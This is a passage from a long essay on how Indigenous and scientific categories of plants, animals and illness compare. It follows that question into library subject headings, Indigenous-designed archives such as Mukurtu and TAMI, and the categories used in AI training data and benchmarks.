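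Wilson and Kemp (2024), in *Perceptual Similarity and the Relationship Between Folk and Scientific Bird Classification*, ran a harder test. They took everyday bird names, at about the level of "duck" or "pigeon", from three unrelated languages: Anindilyakwa (Groote Eylandt, Australia), Tlingit (south-east Alaska) and Zapotec (Oaxaca, Mexico). They compared these with a 1974 scientific checklist, a tree in which orders branch into families, families into genera and genera into species. A local category scores 0 if a single branch contains all of its birds and no other local birds. Otherwise its birds occupy several branches, and its score is the largest number of steps from any of those branches up to the point where they all meet.

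Most categories scored 0 (55 of 77 in Anindilyakwa, 76 of 86 in Tlingit and 51 of 68 in Zapotec). The Anindilyakwa category *yukwurrijija*, which groups two kites, an eagle and a falcon, scored 3.

This is a lot of agreement, but Wilson and Kemp doubt that the gaps in nature fully explain it. They used eleven body measurements, such as mass and beak length, as a rough guide to how alike two birds look, and tested what best predicts whether two birds share a local name. The 1974 checklist, which relied mainly on visible features and behaviour, predicted this better than its 2023 successor or an evolutionary tree. Adding physical resemblance improved the predictions further. With the 1974 checklist alone, the model gave the little eagle and the whistling kite a 39 per cent chance of sharing a name. Including their resemblance raised this to 66 per cent. So part of the agreement seems to arise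 because Linnaeus saw living things much as everybody else does, and it weakens as biologists turn to genes.

The decline is less certain than the agreement because the two checklists do almost equally well on exact matches. The prediction model also treats each pair of birds as separate evidence, although every bird appears in many pairs, which probably makes the result look more certain than it is.

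People who group animals in similar ways can also draw different conclusions from those groupings. The anthropologist Scott Atran and colleagues asked Itza' Maya people in Guatemala and students in Michigan to sort their local mammals, and both groups produced taxonomies that resembled the scientific one. They then asked both groups how far a disease found in certain animals would extend to others. The students based their answers on how varied the infected animals were, whereas the Itza' tended to consider ecology, such as how a disease might pass between animals in the forest.

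### Where the match breaks down

Birds are unusually easy to see and tell apart. The match between folk and scientific categories is weaker in *Folk taxonomy and indigenous names for frogs in Zululand, South Africa*, *Wild plant folk nomenclature of the Mongol herdsmen*, and *The “Hidden Diversity” of Medicinal Plants in Northeastern Brazil*. The last of these covers plants sold in markets rather than the knowledge of an Indigenous people.

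| Names compared | Number of names | Exact matches | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tlingit birds | 86 | 88% | Wilson and Kemp |
| Zapotec birds | 68 | 75% | Wilson and Kemp |
| Anindilyakwa birds | 77 | 71% | Wilson and Kemp |
| Market medicinal plants, one Brazilian state | 138 | 64% | *The “Hidden Diversity” of Medicinal Plants in Northeastern Brazil* |
| Mongol herders' wild plants | 146 | 53% | *Wild plant folk nomenclature of the Mongol herdsmen* |
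| isiZulu frogs, single-word names | 9 | 33% | *Folk taxonomy and indigenous names for frogs in Zululand, South Africa* |
| Market medicinal plants, whole Brazilian region | 165 | 25% | *The “Hidden Diversity” of Medicinal Plants in Northeastern Brazil* |

These percentages are not directly comparable because the studies define a match differently. The bird and frog studies accept a name that matches a genus or family, while the plant studies require one name for one species. "Duck" would count as a match only under the looser definition, so the table cannot show that people know birds better than plants.

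The two Brazilian rows are the most useful to compare because they come from the same study. In the state of Pernambuco, 64 per cent of names refer to a single species. Across the north-east, only 25 per cent do, presumably because people in different places use the same name for different plants. A name that is precise in a village market can therefore be ambiguous in a large dataset that pools records from a thousand kilometres of coast.

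Indigenous categories can be finer or broader than scientific ones. The Hanunóo of the Philippines distinguish more than 1,800 kinds of plants where botanists count fewer than 1,300 species. According to *Can Community Members Identify Tropical Tree Species*, local people often divide culturally important plants into many forms and pay less attention to the rest. Miskelly (2024) notes in *Alternative English, Māori, and Moriori names for New Zealand birds* that Māori often had different names for different ages, sexes and growth stages of the same bird. The Anindilyakwa language, by contrast, has no word for "bird". Its nearest category, *wurrajija*, also includes bats and most kinds of insects.

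The Iban people of Sarawak, in Borneo, distinguish two trees that botanists had put in one species. *Indigenous knowledge settles question of a Bornean tree species* (Mongabay, 2022) describes *lumok* as a robust, widely cultivated tree with juicy fruit, and *pingan* as a slender forest tree whose fruits are smaller and usually hairier. The Dusun people of Sabah make the same distinction. A database that used the accepted scientific name would have filed both trees together, perhaps with the two Iban words as synonyms, and a search for *pingan* might have returned a description of the wrong fruit. *Engagement with indigenous people preserves local knowledge and biodiversity alike* (2022) reports a genetic study that confirmed there were two species, so the Iban categories had been more accurate by biology's own standard.

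By contrast, some local categories are broader than scientific species in Siribinha and Poças, two Brazilian fishing communities of mixed African, Indigenous and Portuguese heritage where Ludwig and El-Hani work. Fishers there recognise a small sandpiper, which covers six scientific species, and a large one, which covers five. The birds do fall into two sizes, so the fishers are not mistaken. They have no need to trace the birds' ancestry.

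In all these cases, one side draws finer distinctions than the other within a subject they share. Some categories differ more deeply because they rest on things biology does not record. Atran observed that Itza' hunters recognise animals by the smell of their excrement and, in the dark, trees by the feel of their bark. In *Indigenizing the Drake Equation*, the Mi'kmaw astronomer Neilson (2026) describes a constellation, the Bear and the Seven Bird Hunters, whose story is tied to the animals and seasons of one land. He adds that in many Indigenous traditions the Sun, the Moon, water and stars can be alive, and that animals and plants are kin. The Runa of the Ecuadorian Amazon hold that forests think.

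Even when an Indigenous name matches a species exactly, the match can mislead if people regard that species as kin. In Ludwig and El-Hani's book, Beatriz Lopes Cerqueira recalls weeding a maize field with Tzotzil people in Chiapas, who told her that their people were created from a local variety of maize, or *ixim*. Translating *ixim* as *Zea mays* in a dataset identifies the right species and would count as a success in any of the studies in the table. But the translation drops the idea that maize is an ancestor. It also includes commercial seed, and Cerqueira, who grew up in rural Portugal with her grandfather's maize, remembers thinking that the company's corn was not the corn that had made her. Counting matching names tests which organisms people group together, so it cannot detect this kind of loss.

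### Agrawal's case against a dividing line

Agrawal (1995), in *Dismantling the Divide Between Indigenous and Scientific Knowledge*, argues that no line separates the two kinds of knowledge. His argument counts against sorting categories into an Indigenous system built on relationships and a scientific one built on descent and anatomy. He was arguing against development specialists who were sympathetic to Indigenous peoples and had begun to praise Indigenous knowledge as a resource. They distinguished it from scientific knowledge by its subject matter, its methods and its ties to a particular context.

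Writers who separate Indigenous knowledge from science held that the two differ in subject matter, because Indigenous knowledge concerns practical livelihoods while science is abstract. Agrawal replies that these writers also credit Indigenous people with ideas that go well beyond technique, and that science now affects almost every part of Western daily life. The writers also held that the two differ in method, because science is open to revision and Indigenous knowledge is closed. But philosophers from Francis Bacon to Karl Popper failed to find a test that separates science from everything else, and farmers' attitudes to new ideas range from enthusiasm to refusal, much as scientists' do.

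Dependence on context fails to distinguish Indigenous knowledge, which supposedly belongs to a place, from science, which supposedly works anywhere. Western technical projects in poor countries often failed because their designers ignored local conditions, which suggests that those techniques depended on context too. And anyone who proposes to use one people's farming methods to help another assumes that those methods can work elsewhere.

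Agrawal also objects that each category groups together very different kinds of knowledge. Azande beliefs about witchcraft have little in common with the decisions of Raika shepherds in western India, whereas Hanunóo plant classification has a good deal in common with botany. The two supposed systems have also been in close contact since at least the fifteenth century.

Indigenous and scientific knowledge may still differ even if the line between them is blurred, just as hills differ from mountains although no exact height separates them. Neilson accepts part of Agrawal's argument, since he says there is no pan-Indigenous knowledge, only Mi'kmaw knowledge, Salish knowledge and so on. But he also lists tendencies that many of these traditions share, such as treating knowledge as relational and studying many variables at once. Agrawal could answer that ecologists also study many variables at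 once. Neilson's description of science is also somewhat oversimplified, because few evolutionary biologists would accept that their field places humans at the apex of nature.

A better reply defines Indigenous knowledge by the people who hold it and their rules for sharing it, rather than by its content or method. If a family in Timor-Leste has rules about who may ask for a recipe, those rules still exist even if the recipe resembles one in a French cookbook. Agrawal himself reaches a similar conclusion. He thinks the important issue is power, and that people who hold knowledge should decide how to preserve it and who may use it. He extended this argument to databases in 2002.

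His criticism does limit what critics of AI can claim. They have to show, for each category and each people, that the category distorts what those people know. Its origin in Western science isn't enough to establish that. *Artocarpus odoratissimus* was a poor category for the Iban's two trees, but "jaguar" serves the Tzeltal Maya and zoologists equally well.

### Ludwig's partly overlapping ontologies

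Ludwig offers a way to do this in *Overlapping Ontologies and Indigenous Knowledge*. Some properties in nature tend to occur together, and Ludwig calls such a group of properties a property cluster. An animal with a jaguar's teeth will probably also have its coat and its way of hunting, so "jaguar" is a useful category even though no single property is essential to being a jaguar.

Suppose a kind K has nine properties, P to X. One knowledge system covers P to U and another covers S to X. They share S, T and U, which is enough for people using either system to identify K, and each group can learn three more properties from the other. In Alaska, scientists counted bowhead whales by sight and estimated fewer than 3,000. Indigenous whalers objected that the count missed whales travelling under the ice. A new census that accounted for these whales estimated 6,000 to 8,000. Both groups meant the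 same animal by "bowhead", so the scientists could use the whalers' knowledge to correct their count.

In other cases, only one side has the category. The Tzeltal Maya recognise a mushroom, *tsa' wakax*, that is typically small, brownish and inedible, grows on grassland and appears between June and October. These properties go together in the highlands of Chiapas, so someone who notices a few of them can infer the rest. They might not go together in the Appalachian Mountains, so a worldwide mycology has no reason to recognise the category. Yucatec Maya soil types likewise reflect depth, stoniness and drainage, which matter for planting there but which the international soil classification often ignores. Ludwig attributes such divergence both to people's different goals and to real differences between places in which properties occur together.

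A project that collects only what fits scientific categories will therefore record the whales but miss the mushrooms. Critics made a similar criticism of a project of Berlin's in Chiapas, which sought medicinal knowledge from Maya communities, assuming it would largely agree with Western science. One critic accused the project of doing violence to Indigenous meanings of nature, medicine and property.

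Ludwig concludes that peoples have a right to what he calls ontological self-determination. If a people may pursue its own goals in its own territory, it needs categories that suit those goals and that territory. A conservation agency that makes people restate everything they know in scientific terms interferes with that right. Ludwig draws on the philosopher Kyle Whyte, who distinguishes what Indigenous knowledge adds to scientists' data from how it helps Indigenous peoples plan their own future.

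Ludwig avoids relativism by holding that any ontology, Western ones included, must be justified by how well it serves its purposes in its own domain. But if a people's right to its categories depended on passing such a test, someone, probably a scientist, would have to judge whether they passed. It seems better to keep the right separate from the test. People are entitled to run their own affairs using categories that outsiders think mistaken, just as voters are entitled to elect governments for mistaken reasons.

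The property-cluster model also explains divergences over mushrooms better than divergences over whether forests think. Ludwig and El-Hani acknowledge that it cannot explain every divergence. If the Runa say that forests think and a botanist says they do not, the two may well be looking at the same properties and disagreeing about them.

### Can contradictory accounts both be true?

Many apparent contradictions disappear on inspection. If someone asks how many kinds of sandpiper there are, a fisher can answer two and an ornithologist eleven, and both are right because they are counting different things. Neilson supplies a grander example. The astronomer Frank Drake proposed estimating the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy as

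N = R∗ · f_p · n_e · f_L · f_I · f_C · L,

where L is how long a civilisation can be detected. Neilson puts this at about a century for societies like ours that leak radio signals. If L means how long a civilisation lasts, Indigenous Australia suggests at least 60,000 years, and with the other terms unchanged N becomes 600 times larger. Neilson says that the two results do not conflict, and he is right, because "civilisation" has changed its meaning between them.

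Elsewhere he goes further and says that relational knowledge can mean holding several truths even when they conflict. He compares Indigenous and Western methods to telescopes that observe at different wavelengths. This comparison supports only the milder view, because radio and optical images of a galaxy record different radiation and do not contradict each other.

The philosopher Paul Boghossian argues against the stronger view in *Fear of Knowledge* (2006). He begins with a newspaper report about where the ancestors of Native Americans came from. Archaeologists held that they came from Asia, while a Lakota official said that his people descended from the Buffalo people, who came from inside the earth. An archaeologist working for the Zuni said that the Zuni view of prehistory was just as valid as the archaeological one. Boghossian replies that if the two accounts describe the same events,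 they cannot both be true.

A relativist might say that each account is true *according to* a particular theory. Boghossian argues that this claim must itself be either absolute or relative. If it is absolute, then some facts are not relative. If it is relative, then it is true only according to a second theory, which leads to a third, and so on without end. The argument is strong against people who think all facts are relative, but it doesn't apply to someone who is a relativist only about, say, morality or kinship. It also doesn't help decide which account is true. Relativism wouldn't support the Lakota official's claim either, because he claimed to know where his people came from, not merely that this was so according to the Lakota.

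Boghossian accepts, though, that our interests influence which categories we use. He denies only that our interests determine the facts, which leaves plenty of room for pluralism. For example, people can choose whether to sort sandpipers by size, but that choice doesn't determine which birds are small.

Much of the argument in New Zealand from 2021 was about whether this distinction is enough. A government working group had proposed that schools give mātauranga Māori (Māori knowledge and ways of knowing) parity with other bodies of knowledge. In July 2021 seven professors at the University of Auckland, one of them Māori, objected in a letter to the *Listener* magazine. They wrote that Indigenous knowledge was important for culture, local practice and policy, but fell far short of science at discovering universal truths. More than 2,000 people signed a reply. The country's Royal Society criticised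 the letter's view of science as narrow and outdated, and received complaints against the professors who were its fellows. In 2022 it decided not to pursue the complaints, and two of the professors resigned from the society.

The two sides often argued about different questions. Daniel Hikuroa, a Māori earth scientist, had argued in 2017 that some mātauranga is accurate and based on careful observation. One of his examples is the story of a *taniwha*, a powerful being, in a stream at Matatā, which takes the form of a lizard whose tail flicks from side to side. Local Māori built their meeting grounds out of its reach, and these escaped the debris flows that wrecked nearby houses in 2005. The story contains sound knowledge of how the stream behaves, and the professors' letter gives no reason to doubt that. Whether to call this knowledge science depends on how science is defined, and Agrawal's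 survey of failed definitions suggests that the answer should not matter much.

A draft school standard in chemistry and biology asked pupils to recognise that *mauri*, a life force or vital essence, is present in all matter. Officials later removed this. The statement belongs in a school as an account of the way many Māori understand the world, but in a list of facts about particles it looks like a claim that chemists could check, and they have found no such force. Amanda Black and Jason Tylianakis, writing in *Science* in 2024, recommended teaching Indigenous knowledge alongside science rather than as science, which would let pupils learn about *mauri* without being told that it is a finding of chemistry. Some supporters of parity would object that this still lets scientists decide what counts as a fact.

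### A medical example

This problem is most pressing in medicine, since a patient can die of a wrong answer. In much of Latin America, people recognise an illness called *susto*, in which a fright separates the soul from the body and the person becomes listless, sleeps badly and stops eating. Healers treat it with ceremonies that call the soul back. Biomedicine has no such diagnosis. Suppose a Zapotec woman in Oaxaca has these symptoms and her nephew asks a chatbot what will help her.

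The healer and the doctor disagree about several things. They use different categories, because the healer groups under *susto* people whom a doctor would divide among anaemia, infections, depression and other conditions. As with the sandpipers, these categories don't contradict each other. A diagnosis of *susto* could even be useful to a doctor. In *Susto, a Folk Illness* (1984), Arthur Rubel and colleagues compared people with *susto* in three Oaxacan communities with other patients. The people with *susto* had more physical disease, and more of them died over the next seven years.

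The healer and the doctor also disagree about the cause. If "her soul has left her body" describes an event that makes her ill, and the doctor says no such event happened, at least one of them is wrong. The healer might mean something less literal, but it would be patronising to assume so just to avoid an argument.

For treatment, the facts matter more than the categories. A patient with tuberculosis needs antibiotics, whatever name her family gives the illness. A ceremony may comfort her and bring her relatives to her side, and researchers could test whether it does more than that. People can respect the family's category without claiming that the ceremony will cure an infection.

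A chatbot that called *susto* just anxiety would misclassify the illness, which could be dangerous because many people with *susto* turned out to be physically ill. Only endorsing the ceremony could be just as dangerous. A good answer would use the nephew's word, explain what healers do and why, and urge him to take her to a doctor as well, citing the deaths that Rubel's team recorded. It could do all this without saying anything inaccurate. Developers would need to check its account of the healers separately from its medical advice, because testing whether a model knows a tradition, as an existing benchmark for Tibetan medicine does, cannot show that the tradition's treatments work.

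Even this answer would rank the two traditions, by presenting the loss of the soul as something "healers" believe and the need for antibiotics as a plain fact. The evidence justifies that for a possible infection. It is much harder to defend when the nephew asks what the ceremony means or who may perform it, because the healers are the experts on those questions.

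## What happened when Indigenous knowledge was put into catalogues and databases

A librarian who receives a book about *susto* has to shelve it under medicine, religion or folklore, and can choose only one. Librarians and archivists have made decisions like this about Indigenous knowledge for more than a century. They ran into most of the problems with category schemes long before language models existed, and have spent decades trying to fix them.

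### The Library of Congress headings

A subject heading is a standard phrase that cataloguers attach to a book so that readers can find everything on its topic. Libraries in many countries use the list of headings kept by the US Library of Congress. The list links headings to broader ones and redirects readers from discarded phrases to current ones.

Until recently its general heading for the Indigenous peoples of the Americas was "Indians", a name that comes from Columbus's mistake about where he had landed. Headings for particular peoples in the United States took the form "[name] Indians", often with a name that outsiders had given them. *Improving Subject Headings for Iowa Indigenous Peoples* (Campbell, Dieckman and colleagues, 2022) reports that many catalogues list works about the Meskwaki Nation under "Fox Indians--Iowa" and "Sauk Indians--Iowa". Headings are also divided by colonial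 borders. A book on Coast Salish botany, for example, may need one heading for British Columbia and another for Washington State (World Economic Forum, *Libraries in North America are revising how they refer to Indigenous Peoples*, 2022).

The Library began replacing these headings in 2024. According to the Library of Congress' *Project Overview*, nine librarians and information professionals from Indigenous nations meet monthly to advise on the changes. In May 2026 the Library approved the first 179 changes, which removed "Indians" as a heading. Its interim rules now let each people choose the form of its own name, even if that form keeps the word "Indians". But by mid-2026 the Library was still working on "Indians of North America". That May it changed "Chehalis Indians" to "Sts'ailes Indians" but still placed the new heading under "Indians of North America--British Columbia".

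Some of the approved changes go deeper than others, as the Library's list shows.

| Before | After |
|---|---|
| Indians--Kings and rulers | Indigenous leaders |
| Indians--Folklore | Indigenous peoples--Folklore |
| Indians--Color | Cancelled in favour of "Human skin color" |
| Bering Land Bridge, listed under "Indians--Origin" | Bering Land Bridge, with that link removed |

The term "Indigenous leaders" drops a comparison with European monarchs. The change to the "Folklore" heading affects only the name of the people, so a cataloguer can still file the story of the Three Sisters there. The Bering change removed a link between headings that had built one side of the dispute about where Native Americans came from into the structure of the catalogue. Archaeologists' books on the land bridge keep their heading.

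The same list has sixteen headings for particular denominations' church work with Indigenous peoples. Cataloguers generally create a heading when there are books that need it, a principle called literary warrant. This is sensible for a library, but missionaries published a great deal about the people they hoped to convert, who had far fewer chances to publish about the missionaries. Changing "Indians" to "Indigenous peoples" in all sixteen headings does not correct that imbalance. The Library's consultants try to correct for it by also gathering evidence of the terms that Indigenous organisations and readers use.

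Changing catalogue headings takes a lot of work. Boyer (2022) reports that NoveList, a company that helps libraries recommend books, changed more than 2,300 of its own headings about Indigenous peoples. Some libraries did not wait for the Library of Congress to act. *Unsettling the Library Catalog* (Pettitt and Elzi, 2023) describes how the University of Denver set out to reduce its use of "Indians of North America". A library that does this has to keep correcting the records it imports from others. The Library of Congress itself is delaying updates to existing catalogue records until staff have time, so a book can still carry a heading that no longer officially exists.

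The Library can move faster, as it did in September 2026, when it changed "Ontario, Lake" to "America, Lake" following an executive order from President Trump. The change came eight days after the proposal was scheduled, with no public comment. Fox (2026), in *Library of Congress*, contrasts this with the decades in which the same division put off other projects for lack of staff. The comparison is a little unfair, since renaming one lake is much easier than revising thousands of linked headings, and consulting Indigenous peoples properly takes time. Still, it suggests that staffing alone doesn't determine how quickly the Library makes changes.

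### Dewey's class numbers

The Dewey Decimal Classification gives each book a number, and each further digit narrows the subject. Critics often complain that it puts everything about Indigenous peoples in the 900s, with history, as though these peoples had died out. The Aanischaaukamikw Cree Cultural Institute (ACCI) in Quebec gives this as a reason for avoiding Dewey. *Adapting Brian Deer for the ACCI Library* says that both Dewey and the Library of Congress would file even a book on the current protest movement Idle No More under "History – Indians".

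In *Indigenous Peoples in the U.S., Sovereign Nations, and the DDC* (2015), Green checked the complaint against every Dewey edition since 1958. Green worked in Dewey's editorial office and so had an interest in the answer, but anyone can look up the numbers. The 1958 edition did have a number, 970.6, for any subject in relation to "Indians", but the editors withdrew it in 1965. Since then, 970.00497 has been only for general history and civilisation, while religion goes in 299.7, social aspects in 305.897 and tribal land in 333.2. Green suggests that some libraries may have chosen to keep everything together, which could explain what critics saw on the shelves.

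Scattering the books creates the opposite problem, because a reader interested in one people has to visit many shelves. It can also separate books about a single practice. Green's tentative list of numbers for missing topics includes three for sweat baths: 299.7138 for religious rites, 391.64 for personal cleanliness and 725.7308997 for bathhouses. Each number suits some books, but a book about a ceremony that purifies body and spirit in a purpose-built lodge would fit all three, and the librarian must pick one.

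Green also accepted in full the criticism that Dewey treated Indigenous peoples in the United States as ethnic groups and never as sovereign nations, a status that would have entitled them to geographic numbers like those for states. Green proposed new numbers for reservations, including 79914 for the Navajo Nation, in a range separate from the states. In the east, however, digits had been reserved long before with counties in mind, and no unused numbers were left. The proposed number for the Seneca reservations, 747949, therefore extends the one for Cattaraugus County, New York, 74794. Because this makes the reservations look like part of the county, Green wanted to add "colocated" to the captions to make clear that they are not.

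Green also stressed that outsiders had drafted the proposal and that Indigenous people still needed to shape it. Revision has continued slowly. OCLC, which publishes the scheme, listed the names of Indigenous peoples among its early concerns in *Debiasing Dewey* (2023), along with Western and Christian bias. A committee of ten librarians, who meet in person once a year, must approve changes. *Examining Dewey Editorial Processes* (Adamich, 2025) found that proposals on Indigenous groups and the Mi'kmaq language were still under review.

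### Agrawal's argument about databases

Library catalogues describe books, but the databases that development agencies and researchers began building in the 1990s held Indigenous knowledge itself, as entries on crops, remedies and soils. Agrawal, who had earlier denied that a sharp line separates Indigenous knowledge from science, argued in *Indigenous Knowledge and the Politics of Classification* (2002) that these databases undermine their own purpose. He called the process "scientisation" and divided it into three steps.

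Suppose a healer treats fevers with a bark tea. She gathers the bark in one season, asks the patient questions to check whether she should withhold the tea, and says certain words over the cup.

1. **Particularisation.** The database's builders pick out the part that looks useful, "this bark lowers fever", and separate it from the rest. The season, the questions and the words go.
2. **Validation.** Scientists test what remains. If the bark works, the entry stays. If they happened to test bark from the wrong month, a sound remedy may fail. They have no test for the words, so these could not have got in anyway.
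3. **Generalisation.** The builders catalogue the entry and circulate it so that people elsewhere can use it, which means stating it in terms that do not depend on the healer, her patients or her forest.

An entry that passes all three steps is a pharmacological finding. Calling it Indigenous doesn't make it more useful, and the healer gains nothing from reading it because she already knew it. The people most likely to gain are those with laboratories and money. This brought Agrawal back to his earlier conclusion that power over the knowledge matters most.

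The argument is strong against databases meant to preserve a people's knowledge, but weaker against those with a narrower purpose. India's Traditional Knowledge Digital Library, which began in 2001, translates remedies from old medical texts into a form that patent examiners can search, so that companies cannot patent them as inventions. Examiners need the kind of stripped-down entry that Agrawal criticises. But these remedies mostly come from written traditions such as Ayurveda, and adding an unwritten remedy to such a library could expose knowledge that its holders had kept to themselves.

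Some of the three steps are easier to avoid than others. Any database has to divide its contents into records, but it can store a song without a laboratory test and without making it public. The designs that tried to do better mostly focused on testing and access, or on who names the records.

### Schemes designed by Indigenous librarians

Brian Deer, a librarian from the Mohawk community of Kahnawake, designed a classification in the 1970s for the National Indian Brotherhood, now the Assembly of First Nations. Gene Joseph, the founding librarian of X̱wi7x̱wa Library at the University of British Columbia, later developed a version for British Columbia. Versions used in the province have main classes for subjects such as self-government and rights and title, which the Dewey Decimal system splits among law, politics and history. These classes suited their first users, including the Union of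 British Columbia Indian Chiefs, which had built up its collection to support research on land rights (UBCIC 2015).

Each book at X̱wi7x̱wa has one call number, which sets its place on the shelf, but it can have several subject headings, which run from topic to subtopic, place and period. The headings use names that First Nations prefer. Adolfo Tarango, then the library's acting head, said in YES! Magazine's *This Library Takes an Indigenous Approach to Categorizing Books* that Western labels make tribes invisible. The books also appear in the university's main catalogue, so students can find them without knowing the library's classification system.

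Deer's system had an Indigenous author, but it did not suit everyone. It puts residential schools under "Education". UBC Library (2017) reports that Epp, who looked after a school district's collection, gave them their own category because she thought teachers and the public would look for them that way. The students in Phoenix who tagged the Carlisle photograph "genocide" might also have objected that "Education" misdescribes the schools.

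Libraries can easily make changes of this kind because no central body has to approve them, and the versions multiply. By 2025 Simon Fraser University had a third version, in which Edwards (2025) credits earlier adaptations by X̱wi7x̱wa, the Union and the Cree institute. Chong, Lauron and Liang (2023), in *χʷəχʷéy̓əm Indigenous collection classification scheme*, adapted the Simon Fraser scheme again for Kwantlen Polytechnic University. Libraries using Dewey can copy class numbers from each other, but a library with its own version of Deer's system has to assign most numbers itself. X̱wi7x̱wa tells other libraries that every implementation is unique and that it is not currently accepting meetings about its own. The case for the system rests largely on librarians' accounts, which are convincing about names but do not measure whether readers find more of what they want.

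Aotearoa New Zealand took a more centralised approach. The National Library and two professional bodies, one of them for Māori library workers, developed the Māori Subject Headings, *Ngā Upoko Tukutuku*, and published them in 2006. They form a thesaurus, a list of terms linked to broader, narrower and related ones. The terms are in Māori, with notes explaining their scope, and the links follow Māori ideas of how things are related. For example, forests and birds both belong to the domain of Tāne, an ancestral being, whereas an English-language scheme would separate forestry from zoology.

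Cataloguers generally add these headings to a record alongside the Library of Congress ones, so a reader can search in either system and a library overseas can still use the record. This makes it easier to search across collections than a separate scheme does. But cataloguers have to describe each book twice, and they need to know Māori well enough to do it. A national library can pay for that work, but a people of a few thousand with no library of its own would find it much harder.

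### Databases that leave categories to their users

In the early 2000s Ramesh Srinivasan, an information researcher, worked with residents of nineteen Native American reservations in San Diego County on a website called Tribal Peace. Residents discussed which topics mattered to them and arranged these as a tree, with general topics branching into narrower ones. They filed their own videos, photographs and stories under these topics. Srinivasan called such trees "fluid ontologies" because a community could redraw them as its concerns changed.

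A tree of this kind suits its makers well when they draw it. Keeping it fluid requires more meetings, which somebody has to organise after the researcher leaves. The reservations are home to several peoples, so even this local tree required compromises. It is also hard to join to another community's tree, because two branches with the same name may hold quite different things.

Later work by Srinivasan with Jim Enote, a Zuni museum director, and colleagues suggested that better categories would not be enough. They showed Zuni people objects from a museum in Cambridge, England, and compared what they said with the museum's catalogue, which recorded details such as material and origin. The Zuni viewers corrected some of these details, but much of what they said was stories about how people made and used the objects. A museum could store these stories in a long text field, where they would be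 hard to search, or reduce them to keywords and lose the narrative.

Mukurtu mainly manages permission to see material. It began as an archive for the Warumungu community in Tennant Creek, in Australia's Northern Territory, where the historian and anthropologist Kimberly Christen had been returning photographs in digital form. Customary rules there restrict who may see some images according to family, gender and other relations, and pictures of people who have died can cause distress. The name is a Warumungu word for a bag where elders kept sacred things safe.

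In the free software that grew out of this archive, each item belongs to one or more "cultural protocols", and each protocol has a list of members. If an item has several protocols, its managers choose whether a user must belong to all of them or to at least one to access it. A recording might require membership of both a women's group and a particular family. Each community also picks its own categories, and two communities can keep separate descriptions of the same photograph side by side. Some communities attach Traditional Knowledge Labels to tell others how to treat an item.

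Mukurtu thus stores the rules about who may know something with the thing itself, by turning those rules into membership lists. A rule such as "ask her uncle first, and not in the week of a funeral" does not fit a list, so somebody has to apply it by hand. Somebody also has to update the lists when people marry, fall out or die. Restricted items do not appear in a stranger's search. This hinders researchers, but it is what the community wanted. Mukurtu runs on Drupal, a general program for building websites, so communities have to move their archives to a new version of Drupal when the old one loses support.

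The most radical design was TAMI, which the philosopher Helen Verran and the linguist Michael Christie developed with Yolngu people and others in northern Australia in the mid-2000s. The name stands for text, audio, movies and images, and these four file types were almost the only categories its designers built in. It had no subject tree and no form for entering a creator or topic. Users dragged files into collections, named them however they liked, and could put one photograph in any number of collections.

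Verran and Christie had a philosophical reason for leaving the rest blank. They held that for Yolngu, knowledge is something people do together, in a place and with the right people present, so a database can hold only traces of it. In this view, an elder who arranges photographs and songs to teach a grandchild about a piece of land is making knowledge again, and a ready-made tree would have fixed some of the connections in advance. The design handles the problem in Agrawal's first step unusually well because, although a file on its own is still a fragment, the system does not present it as more than that.

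This blankness has a serious drawback. If the elder dies without explaining a collection, her grandchildren may have a folder of unlabelled photographs and no way to find out which hill is in them. Outsiders can do little with TAMI either, though Verran and Christie did not build it for them. TAMI was a prototype, so there is no long record of how families coped. Even its four file types are categories, and they would separate a song from the dance that goes with it unless a user put them back together.

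### From catalogues to machine learning

Some AI data and tools reuse categories from older catalogues and databases. The image collection ImageNet took its hierarchy from WordNet, a database of English word meanings, and some developers now sort web text using classification schemes related to Dewey. In October 2026 the Library of Congress reported turning its whole catalogue, about 20.3 million records, into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for similar texts. Newsroom America's *Library of Congress Turns 20 Million Catalog Records Into AI Vectors* (2026) describes a tool that takes a book without subject headings, finds the records most like it, and offers their headings for reuse. The Library points out that the tool cannot invent a heading, because it draws only on real records.

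Real catalogue records contain the old headings. A new book by a Cherokee author will probably resemble older books labelled "Indians of North America", so the tool, working as designed, could suggest that phrase even after the Library has abandoned it, unless staff update the records or filter the suggestions. This is a risk rather than a finding, and an attentive cataloguer would catch it, but each accepted suggestion would add another record with the old heading for the tool to copy.

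In another of the Library's experiments, a language model turned a researcher's question into an imaginary catalogue record, with a title, headings and class number, and the system looked for real records similar to it. The system would have to translate an elder's question into the Library's categories before it could find any records. Downes (2026) notes in *AI Sandbox Series* that the Library has published the embeddings, so other developers can build on them.

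Tests can reinforce old headings in the same way. *LCSHBench* (Tang, 2026) tests how well software assigns Library of Congress headings to 22,346 books, and includes a book only if at least two cataloguing agencies had given it such headings. This rule reasonably guards against one cataloguer's error. Among 465,187 works that Harvard, Columbia and Princeton had all catalogued, the three agreed on at least one underlying topic for 93.3 per cent. But libraries that follow the same list will also agree where the list is wrong. If two of them had filed a Meskwaki history under "Fox Indians--Iowa", a program that used the name Meskwaki instead could lose marks.

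The comparison with machine learning is weaker in other respects. A library book has one place on the shelf, so Dewey's editors had to choose between gathering books about a people and scattering them. A language model largely avoids this dilemma because it can describe a sweat lodge as a rite in one answer and as a building in the next. Anyone who finds a misfiled book can also still read it, whereas a model cannot learn from a page that a developer's filter has removed from its training data.

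Trained models are also harder to correct than catalogues. Cancelling "Indians" took years of meetings, but once the Library had decided, staff could change the heading and leave a note of the old one. A trained model has no entry for the Meskwaki that someone could edit. Responding when permission is withdrawn is harder still. If a Warumungu family asks for a photograph to be hidden, a Mukurtu site can hide it, but a developer who has already trained a model on the photograph has no comparably simple way to remove it from the model. Mukurtu's rules could work for AI that looks up documents when somebody asks a question, as long as the community keeps the documents and the system checks who is asking.

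## Audits of training data and benchmarks

Anyone can look up how a library has classified a book about the Meskwaki Nation, but to learn how an AI dataset has classified a Cherokee web page, someone has to download the dataset and read a sample of it. Researchers have audited open datasets this way since about 2020. They cannot audit the training data of most commercial models because the leading companies keep it secret.

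### Language labels

In *Language ID in the Wild* (2020), Caswell, Breiner and colleagues set out to collect web text in a thousand languages. Their language identification software scored about 97 per cent on clean test sentences. They ran it over roughly 100 billion web documents and asked people who spoke the languages, or close relatives of them, to read samples of 100 to 1,000 sentences. For the median language, only about 5 per cent of the sentences were in the language the software had assigned.

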